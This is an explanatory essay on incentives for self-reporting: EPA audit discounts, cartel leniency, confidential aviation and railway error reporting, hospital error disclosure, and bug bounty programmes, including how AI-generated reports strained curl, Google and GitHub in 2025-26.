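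The Audit Policy fits this account fairly well. A first offender that reports itself pays little, a repeat offender loses the discount, and the letter to the steel mills both offered leniency and threatened inspections. Short and Toffel's findings match what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. The policy fits less well where the regulator has to tell cooperation from resistance. A firm that reports its unfiled forms but conceals its emissions looks cooperative, and it will stay at the base of the pyramid until someone finds the emissions.

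Recent changes at the EPA may show how much the threat of enforcement matters. In a December 2025 memo, its acting head of enforcement, Craig Pritzlaff, told staff to make compliance the main goal of civil cases, ahead of aggressive enforcement or long negotiation (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). The memo encourages self-reporting and voluntary audits, according to the National Law Review. But it did not create an audit privilege or change penalty policies, according to Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook*, so the reward for self-reporting stayed the same.

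Sources disagree on whether the threat of enforcement has weakened. The EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, its highest total in nine years, and carried out 8,300 inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*, reported that former officials credited the previous administration for those results. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that the number of civil court cases concluded between late January and November 2025 was at a historic low. It acknowledged that the agency had concluded more administrative cases, but with much lighter penalties.

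Disclosures should fall over the next few years if Short and Toffel are right and enforcement has weakened, but they should barely change if Stretesky is right. The 538 disclosures in fiscal 2025 don't show who is right, because that year ended more than two months before the memo.

### Why cartels confess

Leniency has a better record against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but for years it received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity from prosecution automatic for the first member to confess before an investigation begins, and possible once one has begun. It also extended immunity to employees who cooperate. Applications then rose to more than one a month.

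The crucial feature of leniency is that it goes to the first firm to confess. Suppose two firms fix prices and each would face a $100 million fine if caught. The authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the cartel on their own, so staying silent costs each firm $10 million on average. Confessing would end the cartel and cost the firm $20 million in lost profits, so both stay silent.

Now suppose one firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its partner will confess. Silence then costs an average of $28 million (0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $10 million), and confessing first becomes cheaper. The partner can do the same calculation, which gives each firm more reason to worry that the other will confess. The pressure to confess can therefore grow even if the authorities get no better at finding cartels.

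Nathan Miller tested the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using every US cartel prosecution over 20 years. The number of cartels discovered rose after the 1993 reform and then fell below its earlier level, as would be expected if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. He estimated that the reform raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the formation rate by 59 per cent. The second figure depends heavily on his model, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

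A firm that is hiding its own illegal emissions has no partner who could report first and claim the immunity, so it can wait as long as it likes. With the same numbers, staying silent costs it $10 million and confessing costs it $20 million. Only a higher chance of detection or a bigger reward for confessing will lead it to report, which is why the Audit Policy depends so much on inspectors.

The closest equivalent to a rival is someone else who knows about the violation, such as an employee, a contractor or an outside tester. Under the Audit Policy, a firm loses its discount if a third party's information would probably have led regulators to the violation first, which gives the firm some reason to report early. But an employee who fears dismissal, or a tester who fears a lawsuit, is a much weaker threat than a fellow conspirator who can gain immunity by reporting.

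## Do workers report errors when they are promised immunity?

Employees often know about an error before anyone else, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their licence or job for reporting it. For fifty years, US aviation regulators have offered lighter punishment to people who report their mistakes. The offer resembles the penalty cuts for firms that report themselves, but it applies to individuals and is mainly meant to find hazards.

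On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

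### Why the reports go to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its own reporting programme in 1975, with little success. Eisenbraun explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that pilots and controllers didn't trust an agency that could punish them. Many also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near-collisions. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish anyone. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

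The system protects a reporter in two ways. The first is confidentiality. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts may use to call with questions. They then delete anything that could identify the people involved, stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone.

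The FAA can still hear about the incident from someone else, such as a controller who saw it. The waiver of sanctions then protects a reporter who can produce the returned strip as proof of having reported within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence. Reporting therefore adds little risk and protects the reporter if another witness comes forward. A pilot's violation usually has several other witnesses, unlike that of a firm hiding its own emissions.

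The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it, with the reporter's name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

The requirement that conduct be "inadvertent" has narrowed the waiver further. According to the law firm Shackelford's page *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that one person's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply.

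An early report to NASA led the FAA to change a procedure in Las Vegas. On a dark night, a controller had cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then directed the plane over high ground. The pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received one similar report, and it told the FAA about the problem.

### The 1979 dispute

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived punishment for everybody involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said.

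Bond had figures showing that the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver prevented another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the hazards that ASRS identified.

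Pilots' and controllers' organisations opposed him, and so did John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA. Burton found that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. In another 40 per cent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Only about 3 per cent of the reports sent to ASRS each year concerned enforcement matters.

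Opponents also had a precedent in an FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. This is the closest thing to a test of immunity in the early history, although the account comes from the president of a business aviation association who wanted to keep the waiver.

The two sides compromised that summer. The waiver would protect only people who could prove they had filed a report and whom the FAA had not already found in violation since the programme began. The FAA would also finish its investigations instead of dropping them when it learned of a report. In return, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations.

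Workers kept filing reports after the change. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA now says it usually receives more than 10,000 a month. But the totals are hard to compare over time. As Eisenbraun predicted, the narrower waiver gives each person involved a reason to file separately, so one incident can produce several reports. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their internal programmes, which began in 1997, according to FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021).

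### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison, because people who reported incidents there lost their protection and then got it back. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*). Accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator supplementary information.

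Denmark's parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to make reporting compulsory and to ban the authorities from disclosing reports. Prosecutors could not base a case on a report against the person who had filed it. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that flight reports rose by more than 75 per cent over the next two years. The regulator also began to receive many reports about air traffic control incidents that nobody had reported before.

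The increase may be only a partial recovery from the earlier fall. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the new law, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them back to only about 88 per cent of that level. This is a rough estimate, because the halving refers to all reports and the rise only to flight reports. The law also changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from immunity and how much from the legal duty to report. The fall in 1998 is easier to interpret, because the main change before it was to confidentiality.

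In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. They abandoned the take-off. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50 per cent, as Moxon reported in Flight International. The trial evidently frightened controllers even though it ended without punishment.

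The Danish and Dutch figures come from aviation bodies that favoured legal protection, and neither set of figures has a comparison group. But the falls in reporting are large, closely follow the events that supposedly caused them, and fit what happened to the FAA's near-collision scheme. It's reasonable to conclude that people report less when they think a report can be used against them.

### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

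The number of reports rises if people become more willing to report, but also if they make more mistakes. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called its record total for 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, but the total could also reflect a decline in safety. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most ASRS reports, that many incidents go unreported, and that the data should not generally be used to identify trends. NASA acknowledges in its anniversary article that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

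Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, are suggestive. Reports showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. The campaign may have first made pilots more likely to report incursions and then made incursions rarer. But the figures count only reported incursions, so they can't separate changes in reporting from changes in the number of incursions.

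The best evidence on accidents comes from US railways, which have a scheme modelled on ASRS. Workers send reports of close calls to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names. A team from the railway, the unions and the rail regulator then looks for causes and recommends fixes. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four sites for about five years each.

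At the first site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41 per cent, from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved. At a comparison site on the same railway, the rate barely changed (2.15 before and 2.35 after). Including a comparison site is a better design than comparing one site before and after, but the first site began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate. It therefore had more room to improve, and some of the fall could be a return to normal after a bad period.

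The second site shows how immunity might prevent an accident. When a train runs through a switch (a set of points) that is set the wrong way, it damages the switch. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves without telling a manager, and the next train derailed. Once they could report without fear of discipline, managers heard about the damage and had it fixed. There were 30 per cent fewer derailments in months when workers filed at least one report of this kind. The evaluators chose that measure after interviewing staff, so the result is less convincing than one from a test planned in advance.

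Derailments fell by 20 to 41 per cent at three of the four sites, though not every fall was statistically significant. A later evaluation by Multer, Safar and colleagues, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2024), found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases but not consistently, and could not rule out other explanations.

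They also found reasons why reports might fail to prevent accidents. Most railways did not formally track whether they had carried out the recommended fixes. Of 232 fixes that railways listed, about a fifth were written communications, such as notices to staff, and only 15.5 per cent were engineering changes.

Confidentiality can also delay fixes. NASA normally holds a railway report for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily match it to a person, and processing can take up to 90 days. NASA can send an urgent warning within five days, but less urgent hazards stay in place while the team waits for the report.

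### People who still don't report

Workers leave a good deal unreported even when the law protects them. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law protects people who report honest mistakes. A third admitted that they had not reported safety information to their airline, or had reported less than they should have. In an earlier survey of pilots in Australia, which has no equivalent law, 53 per cent said the same. The study does not attribute the difference to the law, and the two groups also differed in how much they trusted their airlines to treat them fairly (84 per cent in Europe and 57 per cent in Australia).

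Reporting varies widely between countries, even under the same European rules. *Procedural justice for all?* (Woodlock, 2022) surveyed 187 licensed maintenance engineers in 2019. In Portugal, 34 per cent said they never used their employer's reporting system, compared with 3 per cent in Sweden and Norway. Portuguese engineers were also five and a half times as likely as Swedish ones to worry about legal accountability when they filed a report. The EU sets the reporting rules, but national prosecutors and courts decide what happens after an accident, and engineers may reasonably pay more attention to them. The survey's response rate was only 19 per cent, and some engineers who never file may have had nothing to report.

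The effort of reporting can deter workers more than fear of punishment does. At one of the US railway sites, the share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent while the scheme was running. Among those unwilling, 55 per cent said reporting was too much bother, 29 per cent feared punishment and 23 per cent thought nothing would change. Stronger immunity would do little to persuade most of these workers, but a shorter form or a visible repair after the last report might do more.

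### Hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed the idea of confidential reporting. In the US, a 2005 law generally keeps error reports out of court if hospitals send them to approved patient safety organisations. But in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that staff had not reported to their hospitals 86 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers identified among Medicare patients. This was partly because staff did not recognise the events as something to report.

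Medical errors also often injure patients, who may then sue, a problem that ASRS avoids by excluding accidents. Since 2001 the University of Michigan's health system has investigated such cases, told patients about errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. Hospitals had long feared that admitting errors would invite lawsuits.

At Michigan, the opposite happened. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the change:

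| Per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

Total liability costs fell by about 59 per cent. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because malpractice claims fell across Michigan in the later part of the period. The health system also employs its doctors and insures itself, so it can settle a case without persuading several insurers.

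A 2018 study by Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, other outcomes did not clearly change, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Hospitals can probably disclose errors without paying more, but they may not save money as Michigan did.

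An apology alone seems to achieve less. Many US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued. The offer of compensation may therefore matter more than legal protection for apologies. All of these studies measured claims and costs, so they don't show whether disclosure made patients safer.

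### Does immunity excuse carelessness?

Bond's objection was that people take less care if they can escape punishment by filling in a form. The same concern appears in economic models of self-reporting by firms. It is probably weaker for pilots, because they could die in a crash, and the ASRS waiver is hard to exploit repeatedly because a pilot loses it for five years after a recorded violation. But none of the studies above measured whether immunity made anyone more careless.

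Most regulators now answer the objection with a "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. EU law defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate "gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts". The FAA draws a similar line in its disclosure programme for firms. Its *N 8900.774* defines reckless conduct as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it.

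A mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because someone mislabelled the box has made a mistake, whereas signing for an inspection that never took place is deliberate. A harder case is a mechanic who skips a step in the manual because the required tool is always missing and everyone else in the hangar skips it too. This violation is also deliberate, so the mechanic may lose protection, yet managers badly need to know about it. Such cases may be common, since Woodlock cites research in which 30 to 40 per cent of maintenance staff regularly departed from official procedures, often because they found the procedures inadequate.

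The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and the ethicist Hugh Breakey criticise versions of just culture that focus on who broke a rule, because these assume the rule was sound and can distract managers from whatever led people to break it. Dekker and Breakey want fair procedures for deciding whether someone has broken a rule, including protection for the accused and clarity about who decides.

*The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Mills and Reiss, 2017) uses an incident at Southwest Airlines to show how the trust behind the FAA's disclosure programmes can also lead officials to ignore warning signs. Regulators that offer immunity to reporters still need inspectors who look for problems themselves.

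The line between a mistake and recklessness depends partly on who draws it. Samuel Cromie and Franziska Bott (2016) asked staff at six sites of one aircraft maintenance company how they would judge various errors. According to Woodlock, respondents at the North American sites proposed harsher discipline than those in Europe, and engineers and managers were more lenient than operational staff. Employees deciding whether to report a mistake can't be sure who will judge it.

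## How do bug bounties work, and what do they find?

Pilots and railway workers mostly report mistakes they already know about, but a software flaw may stay hidden until someone, often with no connection to the firm, spends weeks looking for it. A bug bounty pays these outsiders only for valid reports, so the firm doesn't pay for failed searches, and the outsiders lose the time they spent on them.

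Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser as early as 1995. Google, which runs some of the largest programmes today, paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Its largest single payment was $605,000 in 2022, for a flaw in Android phones, as reported in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, but most rewards are far smaller.

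### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher suspects that strangers can read private code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. She first checks the reward table, which shows that GitHub pays the general public from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026).

The researcher also checks the scope, which lists the products and types of flaw that the firm will pay for. GitHub excludes some common findings, such as missing security headers, unless the report shows how an attacker could use them. It generally won't pay for an attack that starts with the victim choosing to download malicious code, because it considers that choice the user's responsibility. Programmes usually offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action, to researchers who follow the testing rules.

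Next she builds a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. GitHub asks for a short summary, the steps to reproduce the problem and what an attacker could achieve. She submits these privately through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations.

Triage comes next, and most reports go no further. At Google, security engineers assess the quality of each report and the severity and impact of the flaw (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that about one in six reports on Google's generative AI products led the product team to act, which is similar to the rate for Google's wider programme.

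Because a report may describe several flaws, or one that others have also reported, the engineers trace each report to the underlying problem and set aside duplicates. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a researcher can earn nothing for weeks of good work.

Researchers and the teams that receive their reports may also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. He wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that researchers normally rated their findings several degrees more severe than his team did. The team typically took 36 hours to conclude that a report described a real security problem, and settling the severity could take longer.

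curl based the payment on the flaw's severity. Under its published rules (curl, 2019), a researcher could claim the money only after the team had accepted the report and released a patch and a security notice. This order gives researchers a reason to keep the flaw private until the patch is ready, though many also set a deadline for publication.

### What early programmes found

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, was one of the first careful comparisons of bug bounty programs. It examined about three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox.

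| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Share of vulnerabilities in security notices that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

The Firefox and Chrome programmes each cost about $190,000 a year, which compared well with the cost of employing full-time security researchers. Firefox paid a fixed amount, while Chrome usually paid less but offered occasional large prizes. Chrome got more than twice as many valid reports for about the same money. The prizes may have helped, but the browsers also differed in their code and their popularity among researchers, so this comparison doesn't show which payment scheme works better.

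Thomas Walshe and Andrew Simpson studied many more programmes in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020) and found that the average programme cost less per year than hiring two software engineers.

In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng used data from HackerOne to estimate how much higher rewards increase the number of valid reports. They estimated that the elasticity of supply (the percentage change in the number of valid reports divided by the percentage change in the reward) is only 0.1 to 0.2, so doubling rewards would bring in about 10 to 20 per cent more reports.

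They concluded that money is not the main motive for many researchers, who may also want to learn, build a reputation or enjoy the challenge. But the estimate counts every valid report equally, and a firm might be satisfied with very few extra reports if they were the most important ones.

### Google triples its top reward

A change at Google in July 2024 made it possible to test this. The company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Before then, the programme's rewards had barely changed since 2013.

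Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google, analysed 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, comparing the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They also looked separately at flaws in Tier 0, flaws that reviewers rated as high or critical severity, and "high merit" reports, which reviewers had marked as exceptional.

| | Valid flaws per month before | Valid flaws per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
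|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The Tier 0 counts and payment rise are calculations from other percentages in the study. They imply about six Tier 0 flaws in the first 18 months and about 20 in the next six months.

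The total rose by 37 per cent, but it isn't clear that the higher rewards caused this. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July 2024 and estimated a jump of 10 flaws a month between them, with a confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The increase in the total also disappeared when they left out flaws in Google Cloud, which got its own bounty programme in October 2024.

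The evidence for Tier 0 is stronger. The same test found a jump of 2.3 flaws a month, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the increase remained when the Cloud flaws were excluded. The exact elasticity deserves little weight because the starting point was only about six flaws, which makes the interval wide. But even the interval's lower end, 2.2, is more than ten times Sridhar and Ng's estimate.

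The result depends on which reports count as valuable. The number of high-merit reports tripled, but the number of severe flaws rose by only about half, even though the average payment for one more than tripled. Across all severe flaws, researchers reporting to Google responded to higher payments about as weakly as those on HackerOne.

The extra reports were also expensive. Multiplying the number of flaws by the average payment gives a monthly cost of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. The increase comes to nearly $11,500 per additional flaw, because Google also paid the higher rates for flaws that people would have reported anyway. About three of the 13 additional flaws a month were in Tier 0, where a single undiscovered flaw could affect users around the world, so the money may still have been well spent.

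Existing participants accounted for much of the improvement. They found more of the top-tier flaws, and the share of reports about second-lowest-tier flaws fell by about half, which suggests that people shifted to better-paid work. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to pay, from people who come across a flaw while using a Google product and report it if the reward is worth the effort. A higher top prize would mainly attract the professionals.

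Other events could have contributed. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in rewards at competing programmes, but they could not check every programme or the brokers who buy flaws to resell, often for far more than a bounty. New software may also have contained more flaws. The study ended in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of the spread of AI tools and the reward increases at other companies in 2025.

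Google's comparison programmes provide some reassurance, because two whose posted rewards stayed the same had no statistically significant increase in reports. But the average payment in those two programmes rose by 76 per cent. Average payments can therefore change because the mix of flaws changes, which makes any elasticity based on them less reliable. Google's reviewers also assigned the tiers and merit labels, so a change in how they judged reports could look like a change in what researchers found.

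It is reasonable to conclude that large prizes attract more of the best reports, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

A bounty prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw. Suppose two flaws could each do $1 million of damage. Attackers have a 20 per cent chance of finding the first before the firm does, and a 1 per cent chance of finding the second. Reporting the first prevents an expected $200,000 of damage and reporting the second only $10,000, but a firm that bases rewards on severity pays the same for both.

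Nobody can directly observe the chance that an attacker will find a particular flaw. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Soodeh Atefi and colleagues estimated something close to it by measuring how often different people independently reported the same vulnerability, using records from Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. If two researchers find a flaw separately, an attacker could probably find it too. Duplicate reports, for which most programmes pay nothing, are therefore useful evidence about which flaws are most urgent to fix.

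"The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs: Case Studies of Chromium and Firefox" concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes it harder for attackers to find one. It also recommended that programmes encourage researchers to spend more time on development versions, where the firm can fix flaws before most people install the software.

The study then compared the kinds of vulnerabilities that outside researchers, internal teams and attackers found, and all three differed. Outsiders therefore found flaws that the firms' own staff would have been less likely to find, but they did not concentrate on the flaws that attackers used. Firms could partly correct this mismatch by paying more for the types of flaw used in real attacks.

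Rediscovery is an imperfect measure of the danger. Researchers who read the same reward table and use the same tools tend to find the same flaws, while an attacker may look elsewhere and won't file a report.

### When a bounty pays for itself

In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang modelled a bounty as a race between ethical and malicious hackers to find flaws in a firm's software. The firm chooses when to release the product and how many ethical hackers to invite. If an ethical hacker finds a flaw first, the firm can repair it before anyone exploits it.

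A higher bounty makes ethical hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw first. In the model, a firm that expects more malicious hackers should invite more ethical ones, but always fewer than the number of malicious hackers it expects. Each extra participant lowers everyone else's chance of being first, and so their expected reward, which is one practical reason to limit the number of participants.

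The model shows that a bounty can raise the firm's profit. It also predicts that a firm with a bounty will release its software earlier and with more flaws, because it can rely on outsiders to catch some of them.

The benefit to society is less clear. Users get a useful product sooner, but with more flaws. If the firm had to pay for all the harm from attacks, it would weigh that harm against the benefit of an earlier release. Software firms rarely pay for all of it, so a bounty could encourage them to release too early. A bounty is more likely to benefit the public when it adds to pre-release testing rather than replacing it, and when the firm fixes flaws quickly.

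### When false reports become cheap

A bounty also encourages people to submit weak reports in the hope of being paid. Between April 2019 and late 2024, curl received 477 reports. About 15 per cent described real vulnerabilities, 19 per cent described ordinary bugs, and 65 per cent described neither, according to Stenberg. He still considered the programme a success, because his team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes.

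AI changed this by making false reports easier to write and harder to dismiss. To illustrate the first effect, suppose a report has a 1 per cent chance of earning $2,500, an average of $25. Hardly anyone would spend a day writing it, but if an AI tool can produce it for $5, the sender can expect to make $20 per report and can send hundreds.

The recipient's effort does not fall in the same way. A long, confident and well-written report can take hours to disprove. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that three or four members of curl's security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

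The share of valid reports at curl fell below 5 per cent in 2025. If each report takes 3.5 hours of the team's time, the team spent about 23 hours for each real vulnerability it found when 15 per cent of reports were valid, and spends 70 hours at 5 per cent. A bounty budget does not cover this time, and volunteers may have to give it for free. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said that popular projects once had two or three reports a week to review, but some were now receiving hundreds at a time.

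Curl's bug bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities when Stenberg announced its end in daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

At first curl was unusual. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. By March 2026 the problem had spread. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were invalid, according to Computing. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying rewards and now accepts only reports that researchers have checked by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise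 online's *Due to AI*.

### When the valid reports arrive

The AI tools soon became much better at finding real flaws. By February 2026, Stenberg was already telling an audience that they could find flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). On daniel.haxx.se, he dates the change at curl to about March, when bad reports gave way to what he calls "high quality chaos".

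That month curl returned to HackerOne without offering any money. The number of reports doubled again, nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg later counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, compared with the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

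The tools improved at about the same time as the reward was removed, so removing it may not be why the reports got better. Still, the reports show that a widely used project can attract many valid findings without paying for them. Someone usually has to pay for a search that takes weeks, but curiosity or public credit may be enough when an AI tool makes the search quick.

Even good AI tools create work for the people who receive the results. In one batch of 45 AI findings that Stenberg described on daniel.haxx.se, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The tool mostly found real defects but overstated their importance.

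The shortage has therefore moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded rewards for curl and other open-source projects, stopped taking submissions in late March. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. As a result of the pause, Node.js, a platform for running web applications, lost its funding for rewards, though it still accepts reports.

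AI-written bug reports are also a problem for large companies. In March, Google warned of a surge in these reports to its bounty for open-source software. Some described made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others found real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google began to demand stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described this as a ban on AI reports, but in its own wording Google asked for better evidence, such as a reproduction of the flaw in its automated testing system.

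The stricter rules weren't enough, and on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google says it had previously offered $500 to $7,500 for these vulnerabilities in its most important projects. It still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with the software before users receive it. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

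Google's own AI tools also make outside reports of simple flaws less valuable. One of its agents, PageBreak, has found more than 500 vulnerabilities of a common type in the company's web applications, according to Keverenge. An outsider with a similar tool may only repeat that work. A company can also have more valid findings than it can handle. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, said that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by flaws found with AI, both by the company and by outsiders, and that this was affecting fixes to Android.

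### Paying less for most reports and more for the best

Some companies have kept their bounties but limited who can earn the largest rewards. GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level from 27 July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, but GitHub now pays such amounts only to researchers it has invited to a permanent private programme.

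| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium severity or seven of low severity. GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of cash for findings that pose no significant risk but lead it to improve its code or documentation. It does not object to researchers using AI tools as long as they check the results.

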